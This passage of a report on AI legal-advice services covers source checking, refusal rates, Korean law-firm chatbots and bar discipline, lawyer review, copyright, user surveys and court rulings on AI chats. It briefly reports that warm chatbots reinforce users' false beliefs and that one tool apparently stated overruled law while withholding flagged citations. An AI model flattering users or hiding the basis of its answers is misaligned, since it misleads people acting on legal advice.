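Links to current law help only if the service checks the rule itself as well as the document that mentions it. In one test, Lexis+ AI gave an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a later case that was still valid and had a positive signal in the company's citation checker. That case described the old standard, but the signal didn't cover that description.

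Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote the statement first and then withheld citations to cases with a warning flag. The missing citation would have helped a lawyer find the mistake. A service should therefore remove overruled text before the model writes, or include it with a clear warning.

How a system divides the law into passages can also matter, because a rule and its exception may end up in separate passages. In *Legal-DC*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a system for Chinese law that splits documents at the boundaries between articles and has the model check its own answer. The whole system beat existing ones by a modest 1.3% to 5.6% on the main measures, but this result doesn't show how much either feature would help alone.

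Checking linked sources is also slow. Zhao and colleagues' experts needed more than an hour per question to judge the documents from several searches. Most members of the public won't do that, so a service for them needs to do its own checks even if it lists its sources.

A system should refuse to answer when it has no good source, but models are poor at recognizing when they lack one. Prior and colleagues told every model to reply that it lacked sufficient information whenever it did. Without retrieval, GPT-5.1 never gave that reply on the 115 questions about recent changes, although it got 69 wrong. Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times and still gave 65 wrong answers.

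Refusals were more useful when the models had retrieved law to read. GPT-5.2 with embedding search refused 20 of the 84 older-law questions that needed several provisions. It got 48 right, which is 57% of all the questions and 75% of those it answered. Opus 4.5 refused none and also got about 75% right. But refusing some questions doesn't ensure that the remaining answers are correct. Ask Practical Law AI made many errors on the questions it did answer.

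A builder could also make the program refuse to answer when no past question is similar enough to the new one. To set the cutoff, lawyers could grade a few hundred trial answers to find the similarity below which serious errors become too common. None of these studies tested such a cutoff. It would also miss the most deceptive cases, such as the 2023 reply about the emailed objection, which would pass almost any similarity test. The date and place checks therefore have to come first.

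## Public services built on lawyer-checked answers

A service can have lawyers read its answers in addition to running automatic checks. Two South Korean law firms with similar names have offered the public AI advice. DR & AJU (Daeryuk Aju in Korean) opened a free chatbot in March 2024 and suspended it that October during a dispute with the Korean Bar Association. Its lawyers had checked the training material but not each reply. Daeryun announced a service on December 4, 2026 that looks up similar past cases and has lawyers check every answer. Neither firm appears to have published accuracy figures, so it's unclear how much the extra checking helps.

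### A chatbot trained on lawyers' answers

DR & AJU built its chatbot, AI Daeryuk Aju, with the technology companies Nexus AI and Naver Cloud. The firm's managing partner, Kyu Chul Lee, said in a statement printed by Asian Legal Business that many of its lawyers had worked on sample consultations in each field of law and verified them. Nexus AI then fine-tuned the chatbot on these consultations. The service covered civil, criminal, family and administrative law. Lee hoped people would use it for problems they found too trivial or embarrassing to bring to a lawyer.

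This method trains a model on lawyers' answers rather than retrieving them. The firm didn't describe any search for similar answers when a user typed a question, so a lawyer reviewing a bad reply couldn't look up which sample had caused it. Checked training material doesn't guarantee correct replies either, as Louis and colleagues' fine-tuned models showed.

DR & AJU called its chatbot the first of its kind in South Korea, but the legal platform Law&Good had opened a free chatbot, Law&Bot, in May 2023. Law&Bot answered questions only about divorce lawsuits. Such a narrow service is easier to check because a few lawyers can work through most of the common questions. DR & AJU's lawyers had to prepare samples for nearly all the law that ordinary people encounter.

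DR & AJU's motive for offering the chatbot was mostly reputation. In The Asia Business Daily's *Developing 'Legal AI' to Enhance Brand Value*, a March 2024 interview, a lawyer from the firm and the head of Nexus AI said that the chatbot wouldn't bring the firm's lawyers any cases directly. When some colleagues asked why they should go to the trouble, the answer was that a stronger brand would let the firm charge its corporate clients 1 billion won for work that had earned it 100 million. Below each reply, the service displayed lawyers' advertisements from Naver, the country's main search engine, matched to keywords in the conversation. A firm in this position has good reason to avoid embarrassing mistakes, but it earns no fee from each answer to pay for a lawyer's time.

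### Checking before or after the user reads the answer

The two developers said it was "physically impossible" for a lawyer to review every reply around the clock. Instead, lawyers would review replies periodically, correct the wrong ones and have the model retrained.

The first claim holds only for a service that promises instant answers at any hour. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question each day and a lawyer spends five minutes on each reply (both figures are invented). The replies would take about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven lawyers. Paying them would be a large expense for a free service, but lawyers could check every reply if users can wait until the next working day.

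Periodic review costs much less, and it works quite well for mistakes that the chatbot repeats. If lawyers read a random share s of all replies, and k people have received the same wrong answer, the chance that the lawyers see it at least once is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With a 5% sample, this gives:

| People who received the same wrong answer | Chance that the sample includes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
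| 20 | 64% |
| 120 | 99.8% |

If the chatbot misstates a common deadline to four people a day, a monthly review will almost certainly find the mistake, but by then 120 people will have read it. A mistake about one person's unusual facts will probably go unnoticed, and many legal errors are of this kind. One GPT-3.5 answer, for example, was based on the mistaken assumption that the owner of a solar installation didn't owe the installer anything. A correction helps earlier users only if the service can still reach them.

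Retraining is also a clumsy way to correct one answer, since the new version may repeat the mistake or get something else wrong. The lawyers would have to ask the question again, preferably in several wordings.

Live review has weaknesses too. Checking sources properly can take over an hour, so a lawyer with five minutes has to rely mostly on what they already know. They may notice that a reply to a suspect doesn't mention staying silent, but they're less likely to catch a wrong citation or to know that a rule changed last month in a field they don't practice in. The reviewer also sees only what the user wrote, and a missing fact is easy to overlook when the draft reads well.

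### The discipline of DR & AJU

In November 2024 the bar association's disciplinary committee decided to discipline the firm, five of its representative lawyers and one other lawyer. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Service Disciplinary Action Against Daeryuk Aju*, the bar objected to the phrase "24-hour free consultation" as a breach of its lawyer advertising rules. The firm replied that it had never separately advertised the service as free, and that offering an AI service doesn't in itself imply a free or unfairly low price. It had already expressed regret and suspended the chatbot.

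Asia Today's *‘Legal AI’ stopped in front of the Bar Association… “Find a consensus* (2025) reports two further objections from the bar, that the chatbot was doing lawyers' work and that Naver's advertisements appeared under its replies. The six lawyers received fines and reprimands. In Daeryun Law Firm's *In the AI era, ‘legal tech’ is the fate of the times* (2025), the head of the firm, which has its own dispute with the bar, put the fines at 5 to 10 million won (very roughly $3,500 to $7,000). These penalties were fairly mild. The bar can fine a member up to 30 million won, suspend them for up to three years or expel them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *How to Handle the Controversial 'Rotok' Disciplinary Action*.

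The reported grounds don't include wrong advice from the chatbot, so we learn almost nothing from the case about how good the answers were or whether periodic review worked. The objection to a program doing lawyers' work could be meant to protect the public, since no lawyer vouched for any single reply. It could also be meant to protect lawyers' incomes. The journalist Cha quotes a bar official who feared "an era where lawyers earn only 10,000 won per hour", about $7, if well-funded AI entered the field. The official argued that bar associations must secure lawyers' livelihoods so that their ethics don't crumble. That concern may be sincere, but a service that gave perfect answers would threaten lawyers' incomes more than one that gave bad answers.

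DR & AJU appealed to the Ministry of Justice on January 7, 2025, a day before the deadline. The ministry's rules give it three months to decide such an appeal and allow a three-month extension, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Legal Tech Innovation' Depends on the Ministry of Justice's Decision Speed*. Even with the extension, that period ended in July 2025, and no decision seems to have become public.

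But the ministry has missed this deadline before. At the end of 2022, 123 lawyers appealed after the bar disciplined them for joining LawTalk, an online platform for finding a lawyer. The ministry didn't decide until September 2023, when it cleared 120 of them and gave the other three a warning that doesn't count as discipline (The Asia Business Daily, *Ministry of Justice Cancels Disciplinary Actions Against 123 Lawyers*). The backlog had grown to 153 appeals by May 2026, and the ministry's committee met only three times in all of 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *Lawyer Disciplinary Actions and Appeals Surge*). DR & AJU's appeal may still be pending, or the ministry may have decided it without publicity.

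The LawTalk decision is only partly encouraging for DR & AJU. LawTalk's users got advice from human lawyers, so the ministry didn't have to consider whether a program may take a lawyer's place.

### The present rules on law firms' AI services

Even if DR & AJU wins, it may not be able to reopen the chatbot as it was. In October 2024, the month the firm suspended it, the bar added an article on AI to its advertising rules. The original Article 5 had two main prohibitions:

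- Lawyers could not advertise that they use an AI program in their work, unless the bar had certified the program and a responsible lawyer supervised it.
- Lawyers cannot advertise in a way that lets consumers use an AI program directly, or that connects consumers to one.

The first prohibition amounted to a ban because the bar hadn't set up a working certification process. Daeryun made this argument, among others, when it petitioned the Constitutional Court in January 2025. The bar had by then begun to consider disciplining the firm over an earlier service, AI Daeryun. The firm argued in a press notice (Daeryun Law Firm, 2025) that the article violates lawyers' freedom to practice their profession and their freedom of expression.

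By October 2025 the bar had deleted the first prohibition, though Daeryun said a separate regulation still required firms to register any AI system they advertise. The second prohibition, which matters more for public chatbots, remained in force. The petition was before the full court, and no ruling has been reported. Daeryun also complained to the Fair Trade Commission, South Korea's competition authority, according to another notice from Daeryun Law Firm (2025). That route looks difficult because the commission had already fined the bar over 1 billion won for disciplining LawTalk's lawyers, and the Seoul High Court annulled the fine in October 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Rotok Lawyer Discipline' Bar Association Wins Lawsuit Against Fair Trade Commission*.

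An obvious problem with the rule is that it binds only lawyers. Someone who can't use a law firm's chatbot can still ask ChatGPT, whose answers no Korean lawyer has checked. Edaily's *허위 판례 기승인데…“국내 법률AI만 규제하면 챗GPT로 간다* (2026) warns in its headline that regulating only domestic legal AI will send people to ChatGPT. There is still a case for holding law firms to a higher standard, because users may trust an answer more when it carries a firm's name. That would justify requiring a check on the answers, but the second prohibition, as Daeryun describes it, applies even to services with careful review.

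The Ministry of Justice is drafting a guideline on legal AI, partly because of a series of invented precedents in court filings. Park Yong-jin, vice chair of the government's Regulatory Rationalization Committee, questioned whether the bar should keep leading the regulation of its own profession in the age of AI (Edaily, *박용진 “변협 중심 자율규제, AI 시대에도 그대로여야 하나”*, October 1, 2026). The bar's president has promised to work with the ministry on consistent guidelines, according to a statement on the Korean Bar Association website.

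### A service that searches past cases

Daeryun's new service is the closest public example of the idea behind LSIM. According to Edaily's *30만건 실사례로 답한다…대륜, 변호사 검수 'AI 법률 상담' 출시* (2026), a user describes their situation, and the AI searches the firm's own cases and consultations for similar ones and prepares an answer. The headline puts the number of cases and consultations at 300,000, compared with 12,952 questions in LSIM's answer bank.

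| | AI Daeryuk Aju (2024) | Daeryun's service (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' material | Sample consultations prepared for training | The firm's past cases and consultations |
| How the model uses it | Fine-tuning before launch | Search for each new question |
| Which answers lawyers check | Some, periodically | All |
| Known accuracy figures | None | None |

The lawyer's check helps most if it comes before the user reads the answer. Edaily's summary doesn't rule out the AI delivering its answer first, in which case a user could act on a mistake before the correction arrives. A late check would still be better than periodic review, because every user would eventually get a checked answer.

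A law firm's files have some advantages over forum posts. The lawyers have usually asked the client for missing facts, and in many cases the firm also knows how the dispute ended. South Korea's main laws are national, so the search is much less likely to return an answer that is correct only in another place. Outdated law is still a problem, because Daeryun opened in 2016 and its oldest cases should be about ten years old, long enough for many rules to have changed.

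The files also contain other clients' confidential information. Daeryun warned that giving its earlier AI program to the bar for certification could leak trade secrets, including such information. A model that answers from client files could also leak it to a stranger, much as LLM-jp drifted into discussing the extortion example in its prompt. Removing names helps, but a distinctive set of facts can still identify a client. The lawyer who checks an answer therefore has to look for facts from other clients' files as well as legal mistakes.

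Live review could also produce the evidence that is missing so far, because lawyers' changes to the drafts give the firm a record of what the AI got wrong. Daeryun could publish how often its lawyers make serious corrections. It could also have a second lawyer research the questions behind a sample of approved answers without seeing those answers first. This second check matters more, since a low correction rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are rushing. If the firm adds approved answers to its collection, a mistake that one reviewer misses can reappear in later users' prompts as part of a lawyer-approved answer.

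### Rights in lawyers' answers

DR & AJU's lawyers worked on their own samples and Daeryun searches its own files, so neither firm needed another publisher's permission. A company building an answer bank from Justia or Avvo might need permission, because copyright can cover the wording of a lawyer's answer, though not the legal rule in it, and an answer bank stores that wording in full. A license from the site might not be enough, since the lawyer may have kept the copyright. The site's terms of use can also forbid bulk copying.

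On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence for training a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. The court held that this was not fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle the question for chatbots. In June 2025, two California judges had found fair use for AI companies, though one added that such copying will often be illegal.

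An answer bank falls somewhere between these cases. Like ROSS's tool, it may copy lawyers' explanations to compete with the site that published them, but it also uses them to write new text, so its operator can't count on either outcome. Nobody holds copyright in US statutes and court opinions, which is another practical reason to retrieve the law itself when it answers the question.

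## What happens when people act on unchecked legal answers

Most people who ask AI about the law use a general chatbot, so no lawyer checks the reply before they act on it. Nobody knows how often this ends badly, because surveys mostly measure who uses AI rather than how their disputes turn out. But two court rulings from 2026 show what can go wrong. One man lost an appeal after blaming AI for misleading filings, and prosecutors got access to another man's chats about his own legal position. Both users bore the consequences, but a lawsuit against OpenAI is now testing whether a chatbot's developer can be liable too.

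### How many people rely on AI

Clio's finding that nearly one in four US adults had used AI for a legal question covers questions of any kind, while JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* covers actual disputes. JUSTICE, a UK legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

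Only 6% of the 233 chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, which is about 14 people, or 1% of everyone with a dispute. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources, such as family, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. But only about 34% of chatbot users had gone to a solicitor, compared with 45% of the others. This doesn't show that chatbots replace solicitors, since people who can't afford a solicitor may be more likely to try a chatbot.

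*Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch. It found that 39% would consider using AI in place of a solicitor, and that 18% had made some kind of personal decision based solely on a chatbot's advice. Nearly a quarter of those who had asked AI for advice on any subject said that it had been wrong and had caused a real problem, such as a financial loss or a damaged relationship. That figure isn't an error rate for legal advice, and it leaves out people who never discovered the mistake. In the same survey, 29% thought AI's advice was easy to verify, which is optimistic for law, given how long even experts need to check sources.

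People use chatbots for things other than legal advice. Of the 77 people who shared their chatbot conversations with JUSTICE's researchers, one had pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Another wanted a script for a phone call with a bailiff. Past lawyers' answers would add little to a request to explain an email, and the user can show the explanation to the lawyer who wrote the email.

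Others wanted reassurance, which may make the legal advice worse. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that people who sound vulnerable get the least accurate replies.

### When lawyers think a chatbot should answer

Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, asked 20 legal experts how a chatbot should respond to laypeople's legal questions. Most of the experts were lawyers, law teachers or law students in the United States. They met on Zoom in seven small groups in August 2023. The researchers had collected 33 realistic questions from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice and from legal practice. They showed each group 20 of these, chosen at random, and seven kinds of reply, ranging from a bare content warning or a refusal, through relevant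 information and help with thinking the problem over, to a recommendation of what to do. Each expert picked two to four questions, chose suitable replies and noted what influenced the choice. The groups then discussed their choices for about half an hour.

The experts mostly preferred replies in the middle of this range. Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose recommended actions. Those who used AI more were more open to tailored replies (p < 0.05). The experts knew only the chatbots of 2023, so some of them might choose differently now. (OpenAI funded the project through a grant program.)

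Most experts accepted chatbots that give legal information, such as the fact that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State. They had reservations about chatbots that give legal opinions, such as that someone who fell asleep drunk in the driver's seat in a parking lot could be guilty of that offense. Predicting who will win a case and recommending a particular step also count as opinions.

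By this test, an answer bank is mostly opinions, because people on Justia ask lawyers what to do and the lawyers tell them. A model that follows those answers will give the kind of advice most of the experts wanted chatbots to withhold. But a strict ban on such advice would also prevent chatbots from telling people to stay silent, which was the most valuable advice in Yao and colleagues' examples.

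A better test is how much the advice depends on facts the chatbot doesn't have. Staying silent is sound advice for nearly every suspect, whatever happened, but cancelling a contract can be right for one customer and ruinous for another. A chatbot could plainly recommend steps that rarely depend on the facts and, for steps that do, explain which facts would decide the matter.

### Facts the user never mentioned

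The experts worried a great deal about missing facts. If Davies's business owner with the late shipment had agreed by email to wait another week, that email could change the advice, but she may not think to mention it. Past answers can't supply this fact, because even those about late shipments describe other customers and suppliers, and the model may answer as if her situation were the same as theirs.

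Even when an earlier case closely matches the user's, its advice can often rest on a wrong assumption about the user's situation. Suppose the right advice depends on three facts the user left out, and each has a 90% chance (an invented figure) of being the same as in the earlier case. If the facts are independent, the probability that all three match is 0.9³ = 0.73, so the old advice would rest on a wrong assumption about 27% of the time.

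The experts' preferred solution was to have the chatbot ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does in a first call with a client. Intelligent Legal Assistant does this. Users may still misremember or distort the facts, and the experts pointed out that lawyers don't simply accept a client's account. Some also warned that follow-up questions lead users to reveal more personal information in a conversation that may not be confidential.

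### Whom laypeople trust

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) tested how willing people are to act on legal advice. Participants, recruited online in the UK, each read 18 short pieces of advice on traffic, planning and property law, half written by GPT-4o and half by three lawyers. In the first two experiments, they rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

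| Experiment | Participants | Knew the source? | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4o's advice both times. The gaps were small on a nine-point scale but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 and p = 0.002). Among people who knew the source, the gap was 0.12 points and not statistically significant. This group rated the lawyers' advice 0.56 points higher than people who didn't know the source did, though the evidence that knowing the source changed the gap is fairly weak (p = 0.04).

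In a third experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or an LLM had written each text. Given one of each, they would correctly pick the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

These experiments measured confidence and recognition. Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was accurate, so the results can't show whether laypeople can tell good advice from bad. The published examples suggest this would be hard. In one, a council had rejected someone's plan for a colored metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer answered that the ordinary planning rules limit a fence's height, not its material or color, so the person might not need permission unless the property was listed or in a protected area. Both replies cite planning law, and a layperson couldn't tell from GPT-4o's reply that it had missed the main point.

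In another example, a father received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", which doesn't seem to be the name of any UK statute. GPT-4o accepted the name and described the offense as obstructing the road. The lawyer assumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. Neither mentioned section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which is the drink-driving offense. The safest response would have been to ask to see the ticket first.

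Whether advice that sounds like a lawyer's makes errors harder to notice seems to be untested, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, the law lecturers Ryan and Hardie describe a test of early chatbots whose answers were often unreliable but well written. They thought the good writing could make the answers more convincing. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may mistake complicated language for good advice. GPT-4o's advice was more complex than the lawyers', averaging 72 against 57 on the Lix score, which adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words longer than six letters, so advice written more like a lawyer's might mislead readers less.

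The lawyers in the study, however, used phrases like "I presume" and "on first impressions", and people who didn't know the source were less willing to act on their advice. A model that copied this hedging might make users more careful. The greater risk may be that advertising a reply as "based on answers from real lawyers" could raise trust without making the reply more accurate, though this too is a guess.

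An experiment could settle it by giving people correct and incorrect advice in both styles and calculating, for each style:

ability to notice errors = average willingness to act on correct advice − average willingness to act on incorrect advice

Suppose people's average willingness to act on lawyerly advice was 7.2 when the advice was correct and 6.9 when it was wrong, and the averages for plain advice were 6.8 and 5.6. The difference would be 0.3 for lawyerly advice and 1.2 for plain advice, so the lawyerly style would be making errors harder to notice. Schneiders and colleagues measured total willingness to act, which can't reveal this.

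### A lost appeal

Mach (2026), in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*, reports on a man who represented himself in court and blamed AI for misleading filings. The court dismissed his appeal and called the case "fundamentally tainted by the appellant's conduct". It evidently held him responsible for his filings even if AI had written them.

Many more people are now taking this risk. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two recent US studies flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, and that the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The figure is uncertain because programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, and it doesn't measure errors in the filings because an AI-drafted filing can be accurate.

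Missed deadlines are harder to trace to a chatbot than false citations, which stay in the court's file where a judge or an opponent can find them. Someone who wrongly believes they have two years to sue may never file anything, so court records probably understate this kind of harm.

### Chats that prosecutors could read

Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a federal fraud case in New York, had lawyers but used Anthropic's chatbot Claude without their direction. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) reports that the FBI searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, which he had created after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The documents contained analysis of his legal exposure, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*.

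In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected Heppner's exchanges with an AI chatbot. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and the work product doctrine covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* explains that the exchanges didn't become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. Experts in Cheong and colleagues' study had warned in 2023 that prosecutors could obtain a user's admissions to a chatbot.

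Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that the ruling applied ordinary privilege rules and doesn't mean that using AI always gives up protection. The judge suggested that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent in other circumstances. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, another federal court reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco* on February 10, the same day the judge announced his decision. The plaintiff in *Warner* was representing herself. People without a lawyer can't normally claim attorney-client privilege for an AI chat, because no attorney took part. They may still be able to claim work product protection, since they prepare their own cases.

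If the friend accused of touching a child had asked LSIM himself, he would have written down his account of the events, which prosecutors might obtain, before the system could advise him to stay silent. A service should therefore put that warning above the box where users type, not in the reply. The warning is even more important if the service asks follow-up questions, since each answer adds to the record.

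### Who is responsible for a wrong reply

A lawyer who gives bad advice can face a negligence claim and professional discipline, and one of Cheong and colleagues' experts noted that this applies even to informal suggestions. AI companies usually rely on disclaimers that leave the user to bear any loss. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy also forbade using its products to give tailored legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. But a chatbot can still give such advice when a user asks about their own case, and the chatbots that Escher and colleagues tested did so in most replies.

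US states also restrict who may give legal advice, through laws against the unauthorized practice of law. Providing legal information is generally allowed, a distinction much older than chatbots. Texas tells its court staff that they may explain how to file a small claims action but not whether it would be better than an ordinary civil action. But the boundary can shift. Cheong and colleagues cite a 1966 case in which a Connecticut court held that a booklet about trusts and taxes crossed from information into advice.

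*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, now before a federal court in Illinois, is among the first cases about whether AI-assisted legal briefs break these laws and whether the developer is liable. Nippon Life, a US insurer, is suing OpenAI over a legal opponent's use of ChatGPT. According to Nippon, the opponent settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later, her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen the case. Nippon alleges that she was dissatisfied with this answer and turned to ChatGPT.

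Kalish points out that Nippon's claim against OpenAI oddly relies on an older law about unlicensed individuals. A 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services seems the obvious choice. If Nippon loses, it may be because of the statute it chose, and the result would then be weak evidence about whether chatbots practice law. A win would not necessarily help users who lost money by following bad advice, because they would still have to bring their own claims and show that the advice caused the loss.

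Basing AI legal advice on lawyers' past answers makes it harder to tell who is responsible when the advice is wrong. The lawyer who wrote an old answer was advising someone else and probably owes the new user nothing. The operator of the answer bank can point to its disclaimer, and the model's developer can argue that the operator chose the material. A service in which a named lawyer approves each reply avoids much of this problem, because that lawyer could lose their license over bad advice.

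### The case for access

These risks have to be compared with the help people would otherwise get, which is often none. *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap* (Hagan and Groff, 2024) cites a 2022 Legal Services Corporation report that found low-income Americans get no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, up from 86% five years earlier. In a 2023 British survey that Ryan and Hardie describe, 52% of people with a legal problem got professional help, 11% got help from friends, family or others, and 37% got none.

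AI could also help people before they look for advice. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) suggests that it may help them recognize that they have a legal problem they can act on. A tenant who doesn't know that the law protects deposits has no reason to look for a lawyer or post on Justia.

For someone with no other source of help, a simple model shows when an imperfect answer is still worth having. Let e be the chance that the answer is wrong, b the benefit of acting on a right answer, and h the harm from acting on a wrong one. On average, the user gains if:

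(1 − e) × b > e × h

If 10% of answers are wrong, the user gains on average as long as a wrong answer does less than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. If 25% are wrong, the limit is three times. A tenant disputing a £500 deposit usually risks little by sending a mistaken letter, so even a mediocre chatbot may be worth using. A suspect who talks to the police on bad advice could spend years in prison, and only a very low error rate would justify that risk. The case for AI is much weaker for people who could see a lawyer, because its advice then has to be compared with the lawyer's.

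The model also includes only the user's gains and losses, although opponents have to pay lawyers to answer bad filings and courts have to read them. UK advice services reportedly struggle with the volume of AI-generated documents people bring in. County court claims in England and Wales rose 30% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, though JUSTICE stresses it can't show that AI caused this. Some of the new claims may also be good ones that people previously couldn't bring.

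Chatbots may not reach the people who most need legal help. Chatbot users in JUSTICE's survey were more likely than other people with disputes to be young, male and employed. JUSTICE therefore warns that AI could leave people who are offline or less comfortable with technology further behind, and asks how to direct in-person help to those who need it most.
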